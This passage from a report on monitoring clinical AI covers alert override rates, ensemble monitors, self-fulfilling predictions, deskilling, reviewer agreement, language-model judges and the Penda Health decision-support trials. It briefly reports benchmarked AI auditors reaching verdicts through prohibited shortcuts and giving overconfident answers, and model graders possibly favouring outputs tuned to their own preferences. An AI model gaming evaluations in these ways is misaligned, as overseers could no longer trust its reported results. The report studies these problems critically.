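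As a check on accuracy, the guidance describes an audit of software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Staff compare the AI's findings with the radiologists' reports, and an expert reviews the disagreements. If the disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department might examine the affected cases and monitor more closely. The guidance lets each department choose its sample size. With 100 X-rays per audit, a rise from 3 disagreements to 8 could easily be chance, but with 500, the same percentages would be strong evidence of a change.

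The guidance also describes a case where simple monitoring worked. After a routine software upgrade to a mammography system, the breast-screening AI recalled three times as many women as before, nearly half of those screened. The clinical team noticed and set a new threshold for the upgraded system, which brought the recall rate back to normal. The team could see the rise from the AI's outputs alone, before anyone knew which women had cancer.

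Disagreement rates are harder to interpret. They fall when radiologists become more inclined to accept the AI's suggestions, even if neither the radiologists nor the AI has become more accurate.

These methods track the AI over many scans, but a radiologist also wants to know whether to trust it on the scan in front of them. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, developed the Ensemble Monitoring Model to help with this. It monitors a commercial AI that looks for bleeding in the brain, without access to that AI's inner workings. It consists of five other models trained to do the same job. Each reads the same scan and answers yes or no, and the more of them agree with the commercial AI, the more confidence the radiologist can have in its answer.

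Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 scans:

| | Commercial AI right | Commercial AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The system gave some warning of 454 of the commercial AI's 592 errors. In the other 138 (23%), all five models made the same mistake, which would have falsely reassured the radiologist. If each model were wrong on one scan in five, independently of the others, all five would share a given error only about one time in 3,000. But the models tended to fail on the same scans, usually because the bleeding was very faint or something else looked like blood.

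The benefit also depended on the commercial AI's answer. Fang and colleagues estimated the effect of radiologists correcting the errors among low-confidence cases, assuming 5% of patients had a bleed. When the AI reported a bleed, its accuracy improved by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. When it reported no bleed, accuracy improved by only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4%. The monitoring system was therefore less useful for finding missed bleeds, which are usually the more dangerous error.

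A hospital would also need many scans to build such a monitor. Fang and colleagues used 18,370 for training, although the benefit began to level off after about 10,000. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief on the same work, suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after launch. It adds that uncertainty is only one thing to monitor, since poor images can also make an AI perform worse.

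### Overrides at the Mayo Clinic

For rule-based alerts, the most common measure is the override rate. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* shows how much data a large organisation has to deal with. From January to June 2023, the Mayo Clinic's hospitals recorded 51,132,636 alert events from about 3,125 alert records. About 1,500 of these records were interruptive, meaning that users had to respond before continuing. Alerts that were passive or never displayed accounted for 92.7% of events, and the remaining 3.7 million or so were interruptions.

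The researchers excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Among the rest, just eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff then discussed why users dismissed them. Four of the eleven show the range of explanations:

| Alert | Firings | Override rate | Panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 303,166 | 99% | Fires if the physician starts before the pharmacist has finished |
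| Emergency clinician not on the treatment team | 169,922 | 97% | Fires when an outpatient clinician opens the record |
| Suicidal ideation | 141,431 | 98% | Uses the problem list instead of the reason for admission |
| Blood transfusion record incomplete | 117,186 | 96% | Regulations require records that staff cannot always complete during the encounter |

The suicide alert was meant to make nurses request a specialist assessment for inpatients with suicidal thoughts. But diagnoses such as depression triggered it if they were on the patient's problem list, a running list of conditions that can include old ones. Someone with depression on the list could therefore trigger it when admitted for a hip replacement. Nurses also could not act on the alert from within it, so a nurse who requested the assessment elsewhere in the record might have been counted as overriding it.

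Another alert warned that a patient was not in the right kind of isolation for an infection. The dashboard showed that its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, but not why. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews revealed that the rise came when the clinic stopped requiring masks for everyone, and that bedside nurses at the site with most of the overrides thought isolation checks were the infection-control team's job. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to that team.

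Staff may often override an alert that works as designed, so the most overridden alerts are not necessarily the "most malfunctioning", as the study calls them. The panel attributed four of the top eight to regulatory requirements. Suppose users dismiss each of two alerts 95% of the time. The first is wrong every time they dismiss it, while the second is always right but appears when nurses are too busy to act. The hospital should redesign or remove the first, but removing the second could kill someone. A reviewer has to read a sample of the patients' charts to tell them apart.

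An override rate also cannot reveal missing alerts, because it counts only alerts that appeared. A patient admitted after an overdose, with no psychiatric diagnosis on the problem list, might never have triggered the suicide alert and would then be missing from the 141,431 firings. Counting firings can help when an alert stops altogether, as the amiodarone alert in Boston did. It doesn't help with the gout rule that re-enabled naproxen, because the combination of conditions is so rare that almost no warnings would be expected anyway. If a physician accepted that naproxen recommendation, the dashboard would count it as a success.

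### When the model changes the outcome

A useful model can also make its own performance figures worse. The invented sepsis model described earlier flagged 1,500 of 10,000 patients, including 300 of the 500 who developed sepsis. If the alerts go live and early treatment prevents half of those 300 cases, the 150 patients who avoid sepsis will be counted as false alarms.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts live |
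|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 300 | 150 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 98% |

The model gives every patient the same score as before and has prevented 150 cases of sepsis. But the dashboard shows a steep decline in performance, because the program counts each prevented case as a false alarm. Feng and colleagues write that a more effective AI will appear to degrade faster.

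Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations. They took a published model, added treatments for some of the patients it had flagged, and assumed some of these treatments worked. The AUROC fell substantially even though the model's predictions had not changed. In further simulations, the model led clinicians to treat an additional 16% of patients, which distorted measured sensitivity by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, relative to their true values. Negative predictive value did not change, because the simulated model influenced treatment only through its alerts.

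Retraining the model on the new records can have serious consequences. In those records, patients with the same warning signs developed sepsis only half as often, so the retrained model gives such patients a lower risk. Some of them then fall below the threshold and lose the early treatment that had protected them. People who update live models know this problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a score used in Scotland. Family doctors can already see the previous version and may act on it, which complicates any update based on recent admissions.

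One remedy is to hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and measure performance on them. This works statistically, but it is hard to justify once clinicians rely on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many outcomes the treatment prevented and put them back into the calculation. In the example, the alerts prevented 150 cases among 10,000 patients, or 1.5%, and the model flagged 15% of patients. The corrected positive predictive value is

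10% + 1.5% / 15% = 20%

which is the true figure. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. It also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or encounter, which excludes a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

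A harmful model can produce the opposite pattern. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. A model predicts which patients will live for six months, and the hospital treats only those patients, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help.

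Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the fast-growing group, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Before the new policy, everyone received radiotherapy and the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the policy, the fast-growing group goes without radiotherapy, and 20 more people die within six months. Because survival now differs more between the two groups, the AUROC rises to 0.71, which a dashboard would show as an improvement.

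van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen with many models, although their proof assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because outcomes would have changed if the model had affected them.

Retraining can strengthen a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. The patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. Retraining the model on this death and others like it lowers its survival predictions for such patients.

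So a hospital can't tell from a rise or fall in accuracy alone whether a model is helping. It has to find out whether patients do better with the model than without it, which usually requires a comparison group.

### Clinicians' skill without the AI

Regular use of AI may also change how well clinicians work without it, and monitoring the AI's accuracy would not show this. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps during the examination, and doctors then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

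In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not assign the two periods at random, and Zhou notes that they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years'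 experience could lose a skill in three months, and they may have changed their habits instead.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

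| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after using the AI than before. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another study, likewise calls that study's results a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

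A lasting loss of skill therefore seems unproven, but a decline while doctors switch between working with and without AI remains plausible. A hospital can check for such a decline by tracking unassisted examinations separately. This matters most if the hospital expects its staff to take over when the software fails.

### Five rows from a log

Most of the measures described so far treat each row of the record separately. A program gives each row a value, such as 1 if the user dismissed an alert and 0 if not, and then averages the values. Such an average cannot capture a rule that connects several rows about the same patient.

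Take the rule that software may close a patient's food need only after that patient has received food. Here are two versions of the same five-row log, for two patients of the same age with the same diagnoses:

| Row | Event | Patient in log 1 | Patient in log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse records a food need | A | A |
| 2 | Nurse records a food need | B | B |
| 3 | Food bank confirms a delivery | A | A |
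| 4 | Software closes a food need | A | B |
| 5 | Nurse gives a flu vaccination | B | A |

In log 1, the software follows the rule: it closes A's need after A has received food and leaves B's need open. Log 2 breaks the rule because the software closes B's need although B has received nothing.

Any average over the rows is the same for both logs. In each, two rows out of five record a need, one records a delivery and one records a closure. Each patient even has the same number of rows in both logs. In general, such a measure has the form

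M = (g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₅)) / 5

where x is the content of a row apart from the patient's name, and g is whatever value the program gives it. Swapping the names in rows 4 and 5 changes none of the five values, so M stays the same whatever g is. A million more rows would not help, and neither would a more sensitive control chart. The statistical tests that Dolin and colleagues propose have a similar limit, because they assume that the records within each period are independent of one another. Dolin and colleagues name dependence over time as a subject for future work.

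A different kind of query can easily find the violation. Each time the software closes a patient's food need, a program can check for an earlier delivery to that patient. Monitors that track obligations across visits work this way, but someone has to write the rule first.

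## Review of outputs by clinicians and language models

Reviewers can read the text of each alert or note, which a dashboard reduces to a number. A reviewer with all five rows of the second log would probably notice that the software had marked B's food need as closed before B received any food. Few reviewers of clinical AI see that much of a patient's history. How much they see depends on whether they are approving an output, auditing past charts or serving on an expert panel.

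Approval happens before an output takes effect. For example, a nurse opens a draft reply to a patient, corrects it and sends it. The patient's whole record is available, but a nurse with 60 messages to answer will probably read little beyond the latest message.

In a chart audit, reviewers read a sample of past visits, often with the AI's output beside the clinician's note. They have more time than the nurse, but they usually see only one visit per patient, after the patient has gone home.

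Expert panels rate answers to written cases before launch, so they see only the history included in each case. For example, in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated answers to 507 Kenyan cases without knowing whether each answer came from a clinician or one of five language models.

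Only a clinician's approval can stop a particular error from reaching a patient, and some regulation depends on it. British medical device law, for example, excludes many ambient scribes on the understanding that a clinician reviews what they write.

### Approving drafts and recommendations

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. This is mildly reassuring, since someone who edits a draft has presumably read it. But the studies often measured editing by how much text changed, so a nurse who softens the tone and overlooks a wrong dose can look more careful than one who corrects only the dose.

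Reviewers also cannot detect some errors from the draft alone. For example, a reply meant for a teenager may be accurate but reveal confidential information to a parent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy had written the message, the model recognised this only 76% of the time, though it disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases.

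Experiments with deliberately wrong advice test reviewers more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
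|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The effect may be larger or smaller in practice, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose how often it erred. A real product that errs less often would mislead radiologists on fewer scans, but it would also give them less reason to stay alert.

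Language models have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician's first answer was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

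A citation made the physicians more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong:

| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician accepts the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician rejects the advice | 92% | 35% |

A citation therefore raises the physicians' accuracy by 43 percentage points when the model is right and the physician is wrong, and lowers it by 57 points when the physician is right and the model is wrong. On these figures, citations improve the physicians' overall accuracy only if the model is right in more than 57% of the disagreements in which one of the two is right. Citations may not account for the whole difference, since the questions for which the model could cite a source may have differed from the rest.

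Explanations don't seem to protect clinicians from biased AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but that biased output removed much of the benefit. Having the model reason further did not restore that benefit.

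The evidence from real clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that looked for signs of copying in physicians' notes. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, the trial did not deliberately include wrong assessments, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have responded to one.

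Approval probably works better when the reviewer can check an output quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A scribe that links "no known allergies" to the point in the recording where the patient said so lets the clinician check the entry in seconds. But the link helps only if the clinician opens it, and the experiment with citations suggests that a link can be persuasive even if nobody opens it.

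The order in which clinicians see the advice seems to matter less than one might expect. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second opinion.

### Auditing AI Consult in Kenya

Unusually thorough reviews have examined Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. In February 2024 Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a button in the record system that sent notes from the current visit to a language model and returned advice.

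*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team soon audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026), an outside panel of 30 Kenyan physicians judged the model's advice harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, the 7.8% mentioned earlier for Kenyan clinics. For each visit, the physicians saw the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

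Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two audits. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by the internal team's standard, the team would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none in 99. More likely, the two groups had different standards. The outside panel rated only 37 cases (2.5%) as major safety concerns, and at that rate an audit of 99 outputs would find none about 8% of the time. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37, and a later check found that many were matters of judgement.

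Clinicians at least partly followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages are not quite comparable, although Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. In most of the major cases, the model had failed to correct, or had endorsed, a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually required a change.

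### The Penda Health study

The second version of AI Consult, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician moves on from a field such as diagnosis or medications. The model reads the notes so far and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician may open. Red interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing.

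Penda and OpenAI studied the tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool. For the other clinicians, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 patient visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it.

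The researchers then drew a random sample of 5,666 visits for 108 physicians to rate, 29 of them from Kenya. A physician saw the notes from one visit: the patient's age, sex, vital signs and complaint, the clinical note, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan. Nothing indicated whether the clinician had used AI. The physician rated four aspects of care from 1 to 5, and the study counted a 1 or 2 as an error. These are the results from March onwards, after a month for clinicians to get used to the tool:

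| Aspect of care | Relative reduction in errors | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

The tool helped, but the treatment figures imply that the physician raters still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with it, compared with about 57% without it.

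During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. Clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. This is some of the best evidence that the way an organisation runs a review can change its results. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

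The ratings measure what clinicians wrote, which is not always what they did. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the large improvement in history-taking may therefore come from better records of the same questions. The raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which longer notes are less likely to explain.

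Patients' reports were less conclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only about 39% of patients for this follow-up.

### Twelve safety reports and a later trial

During the study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports. For each report, reviewers asked whether AI Consult had contributed to the harm or could have prevented it.

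| Reviewers' finding | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The model raised an alert that might have prevented or reduced harm | 3 | 3 |
| The model failed to suggest a safer alternative | 0 | 3 |
| The notes lacked the necessary information, or the patient left early | 2 | 1 |

Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The hidden model had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. It produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. This was early in the first month, when such alerts did not appear reliably.

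The reviewers found no case in which the model's advice had caused harm. One of its three failures involved a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. Recognizing that failure requires knowing only two facts, the drug and the pregnancy, so even shallow errors got through.

Twelve is also very small compared with the number of errors estimated from the ratings. If about half of all visits contained a treatment error, the study period included about 20,000 such visits.

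A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned transfers to higher-level care, and death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

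Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and one of them told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

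As in the earlier study, the notes improved more clearly than the outcomes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate with the tool. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and found 92% mostly or definitely safe and 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully and 573 partly. The panel thought 716 of the decisions to follow or not follow the advice were unjustified. These clinicians mostly trusted good advice too little, unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who trusted wrong suggestions too much.

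### What ratings of single visits leave out

Suppose a patient visits a clinic three times in a year, for a cough, a rash and a sore back, and has high blood pressure each time. At each visit, the clinician treats the complaint properly and reasonably attributes the reading to pain or stress. If three physicians each reviewed one visit, they could all rate the care as good, even though nobody has diagnosed the patient's hypertension.

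The Penda study was poorly suited to finding failures of this kind. The form showed raters a single visit. The researchers also excluded the clinics' blood pressure programme, routine baby checks and telemedicine, where much of the repeated contact happens. They excluded a further 1,166 visits because the patient saw clinicians from both groups, usually at a change of shift. This kept the groups separate but removed the handovers, when one clinician may not learn what another had planned. The later trial excluded vaccinations and routine antenatal care.

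Sampling more visits in the same way would not help much. The raters saw about one visit in seven. If a failure takes four visits to unfold, as with the food need that the clean-up routine closed, the chance that the sample includes all four is about 1 in 2,400, and even then a different physician might rate each one. An audit that chose one patient in seven and gave all of each patient's visits to a single reviewer would take about as much reading and could find one such failure in seven.

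### How far reviewers agree

An audit's verdict also depends on who reads the chart. The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two physicians look for treatment errors in the same 100 visits:

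| | B finds an error | B finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| A finds an error | 31 | 19 |
| A finds no error | 19 | 31 |

They agree on 62 visits. Since each finds errors in half of the visits, they would agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24.

In the Penda study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests, which Korom and colleagues call fair. The raters had received training, reference examples for every score and regular chances to ask questions, so another training session would probably not have raised agreement much. Korom and colleagues also report that two ratings of the same visit were within one point of each other 66% to 78% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if both raters picked scores from 1 to 5 at random.

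Low agreement between raters matters less when comparing groups than when judging one patient. Raters who do not know which clinicians used AI make similar mistakes about both groups, and these partly cancel out over thousands of visits. If anything, random mistakes make a real difference look smaller. But a judgment about one patient usually comes from a single rater, since three-quarters of the rated visits had only one, and in the example above, B confirms only 31 of the 50 errors that A finds.

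A larger panel helps if its members make independent mistakes. Suppose each visit either contains an error or does not, and every physician is equally likely to be right about it. Agreement on 62% of visits then means each physician is right about 74% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of five about 89%. Adding members doesn't help with something none of them can see, such as a drug that another clinic prescribed.

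Percentage agreement is misleading for rare harms. If two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 outputs as dangerous and have only one flagged output in common, they agree on 92 outputs but disagree on eight of the nine that at least one of them flagged. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.16, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree on most outputs by chance.

### Language models as judges

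Physicians' time is expensive, so developers increasingly use a language-model judge to grade another system's outputs. The developer writes a rubric listing what a good answer should and should not contain. The judge receives the rubric, the case and the answer in a prompt, and marks each rubric item. To calibrate the judge, the developer has physicians grade some of the same answers.

Take a draft reply to a patient on warfarin who asks about taking naproxen for back pain. The draft advises against naproxen and suggests paracetamol. The rubric is invented:

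| Item | Points | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against naproxen | 5 | Yes |
| Asks about signs of bleeding, such as black stools | 3 | No |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 2 | Yes |
| Recommends another anti-inflammatory painkiller | −5 | No |

The draft earns 7 of 10 points. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, works similarly. The score depends heavily on what information the judge receives. If the warfarin appears only in a note from last year and the prompt contains only today's message, neither the rubric nor the judge has a basis for penalizing naproxen.

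Korom and colleagues gave the raters' instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. They chose GPT-4.1 because work on HealthBench had found it to be a strong grader. Both models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. For errors in history-taking, kappa was 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, 0.31 between o3 and a physician, and 0.26 between two physicians.

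This is encouraging, but physicians who disagree so often make a poor standard for calibration. In the simplified example, where each physician is right 74% of the time, even a judge that was always right would reach a kappa of only 0.49 against one physician. Kappas of about 0.3 therefore can't show whether a judge is better or worse than a good physician. They are also a poor measure of rare failures, which barely affect the average.

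The model judges also rated AI Consult more favorably than the physicians did. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% from GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% from o3's, compared with 12.7% from the physicians'. This may be because, as Korom and colleagues suggest, an OpenAI model had already checked these notes. Clinicians had revised them until the signal turned green, and two more OpenAI models then graded the result. If the models share preferences, for example for fuller notes, the clinicians had in effect been revising them to suit the graders.

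GPT-4.1 could rate every visit, so its confidence interval was narrow, from 19.4% to 23.7%. The physicians' interval was 6.8% to 18.3%, and the two do not overlap. Rating more visits reduces random error but not a bias that affects every rating.

AI Consult's own signals show that a judge can help find errors but can't rule them out. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, 54% of those with yellow and 34% of those with green. A clinic looking for errors would do well to read the red charts first, but it should not treat green as proof of safety, since the physicians judged that about a third of those visits contained a treatment error.

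### Judges with the whole record

A language model can read years of records in minutes, and few human auditors have time to read that much. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on this kind of audit, using 750 cases from real hospital records. Each system had to search the record, apply the relevant clinical policy and answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

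The systems gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. This is a substantial achievement because the tasks include combining evidence from several years and establishing that something did not happen. But the systems reached some of the right verdicts through prohibited shortcuts. When the researchers stopped crediting those verdicts, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed.

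Every system also gave a definite answer too often when the record could not settle the question. In a safety review, a judge that sees only the fifth visit of the patient whose food need disappeared should answer "lack of data", because that visit alone does not show why the list is empty. A judge that tends to give definite answers may well return a false-safe verdict instead.

### Clinicians testing a telephone agent

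Hippocratic AI's agent telephones older adults with chronic conditions. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people at the company, describes 306,965 test interactions with 6,527 American clinicians, most of them nurses, who talked with the agent and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. Nurses at the company reviewed the flagged concerns and judged their severity, and physicians decided the difficult cases.

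The company tested four successive versions in this way and used the findings to improve each one:

| Advice | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with potential for minor harm | 1.89% | 0.08% |
| Wrong, with risk of severe harm | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| Wrong, with risk of death | 0.05% | 0.00% |

In the final version, 99.58% of the advice was correct. The clinicians helped to find dangerous faults in the early versions, and no hospital could test a product this thoroughly itself.

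Mukherjee and colleagues describe the risk of severe harm as completely eliminated, but finding no severe errors in testing does not establish that. The confidence interval around the 99.58% implies about 64,000 test interactions for the final version. By the rule of three, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 1 in 21,000. The company's agents have made more than 10 million calls to patients, and at that rate about 470 of them would have included a severe error. The real number may be far lower, but these tests cannot rule out 470.

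The company's reviewers also saw only what the first clinician had flagged. A clinician who hears wrong advice about a dose may well object, but is less likely to notice during the conversation that the agent never asked about a second medication. If the clinician did not flag that omission, the company's nurses and physicians would not have reviewed it.

Some of the company's other checks do not depend on anyone's judgement. When the agent books an appointment, for example, software can query the scheduling system to confirm that the booking exists. For most other aspects of a conversation, the company uses language-model judges, which are trained on the clinicians' assessments and score every call instead of a sample. These judges also assess whether the agent refers to earlier calls appropriately. To detect that the agent has stopped asking about a food need from the first call, a judge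 would need that call's transcript or a reliable record of what the patient said.

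## Incident reports and device surveillance

Tests, dashboards and audits all depend on somebody deciding to look at the software. An incident report starts with a patient instead. Suppose an ambient scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a clinic note. A month later, a hospital physician relies on that note and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient comes out in hives. The scribe's maker will hear about this only if several people act in turn:

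| Step | What has to happen | How the trail can end |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A nurse connects the hives with the antibiotic | The rash appears after the patient has gone home |
| Suspect | The nurse asks why the note listed no allergy | Everyone assumes the prescriber was careless |
| Report | The nurse fills in the hospital's incident form | The ward is busy, or the nurse fears getting a colleague into trouble |
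| Classify | A safety analyst records that a scribe wrote the note | The analyst files the case as an ordinary medication error |
| Pass on | The hospital tells the maker or an outside body | No rule requires it |

The losses multiply. If half of all cases survive each of the five steps, the maker hears about 3 in 100.

### Harm that hospitals do not record

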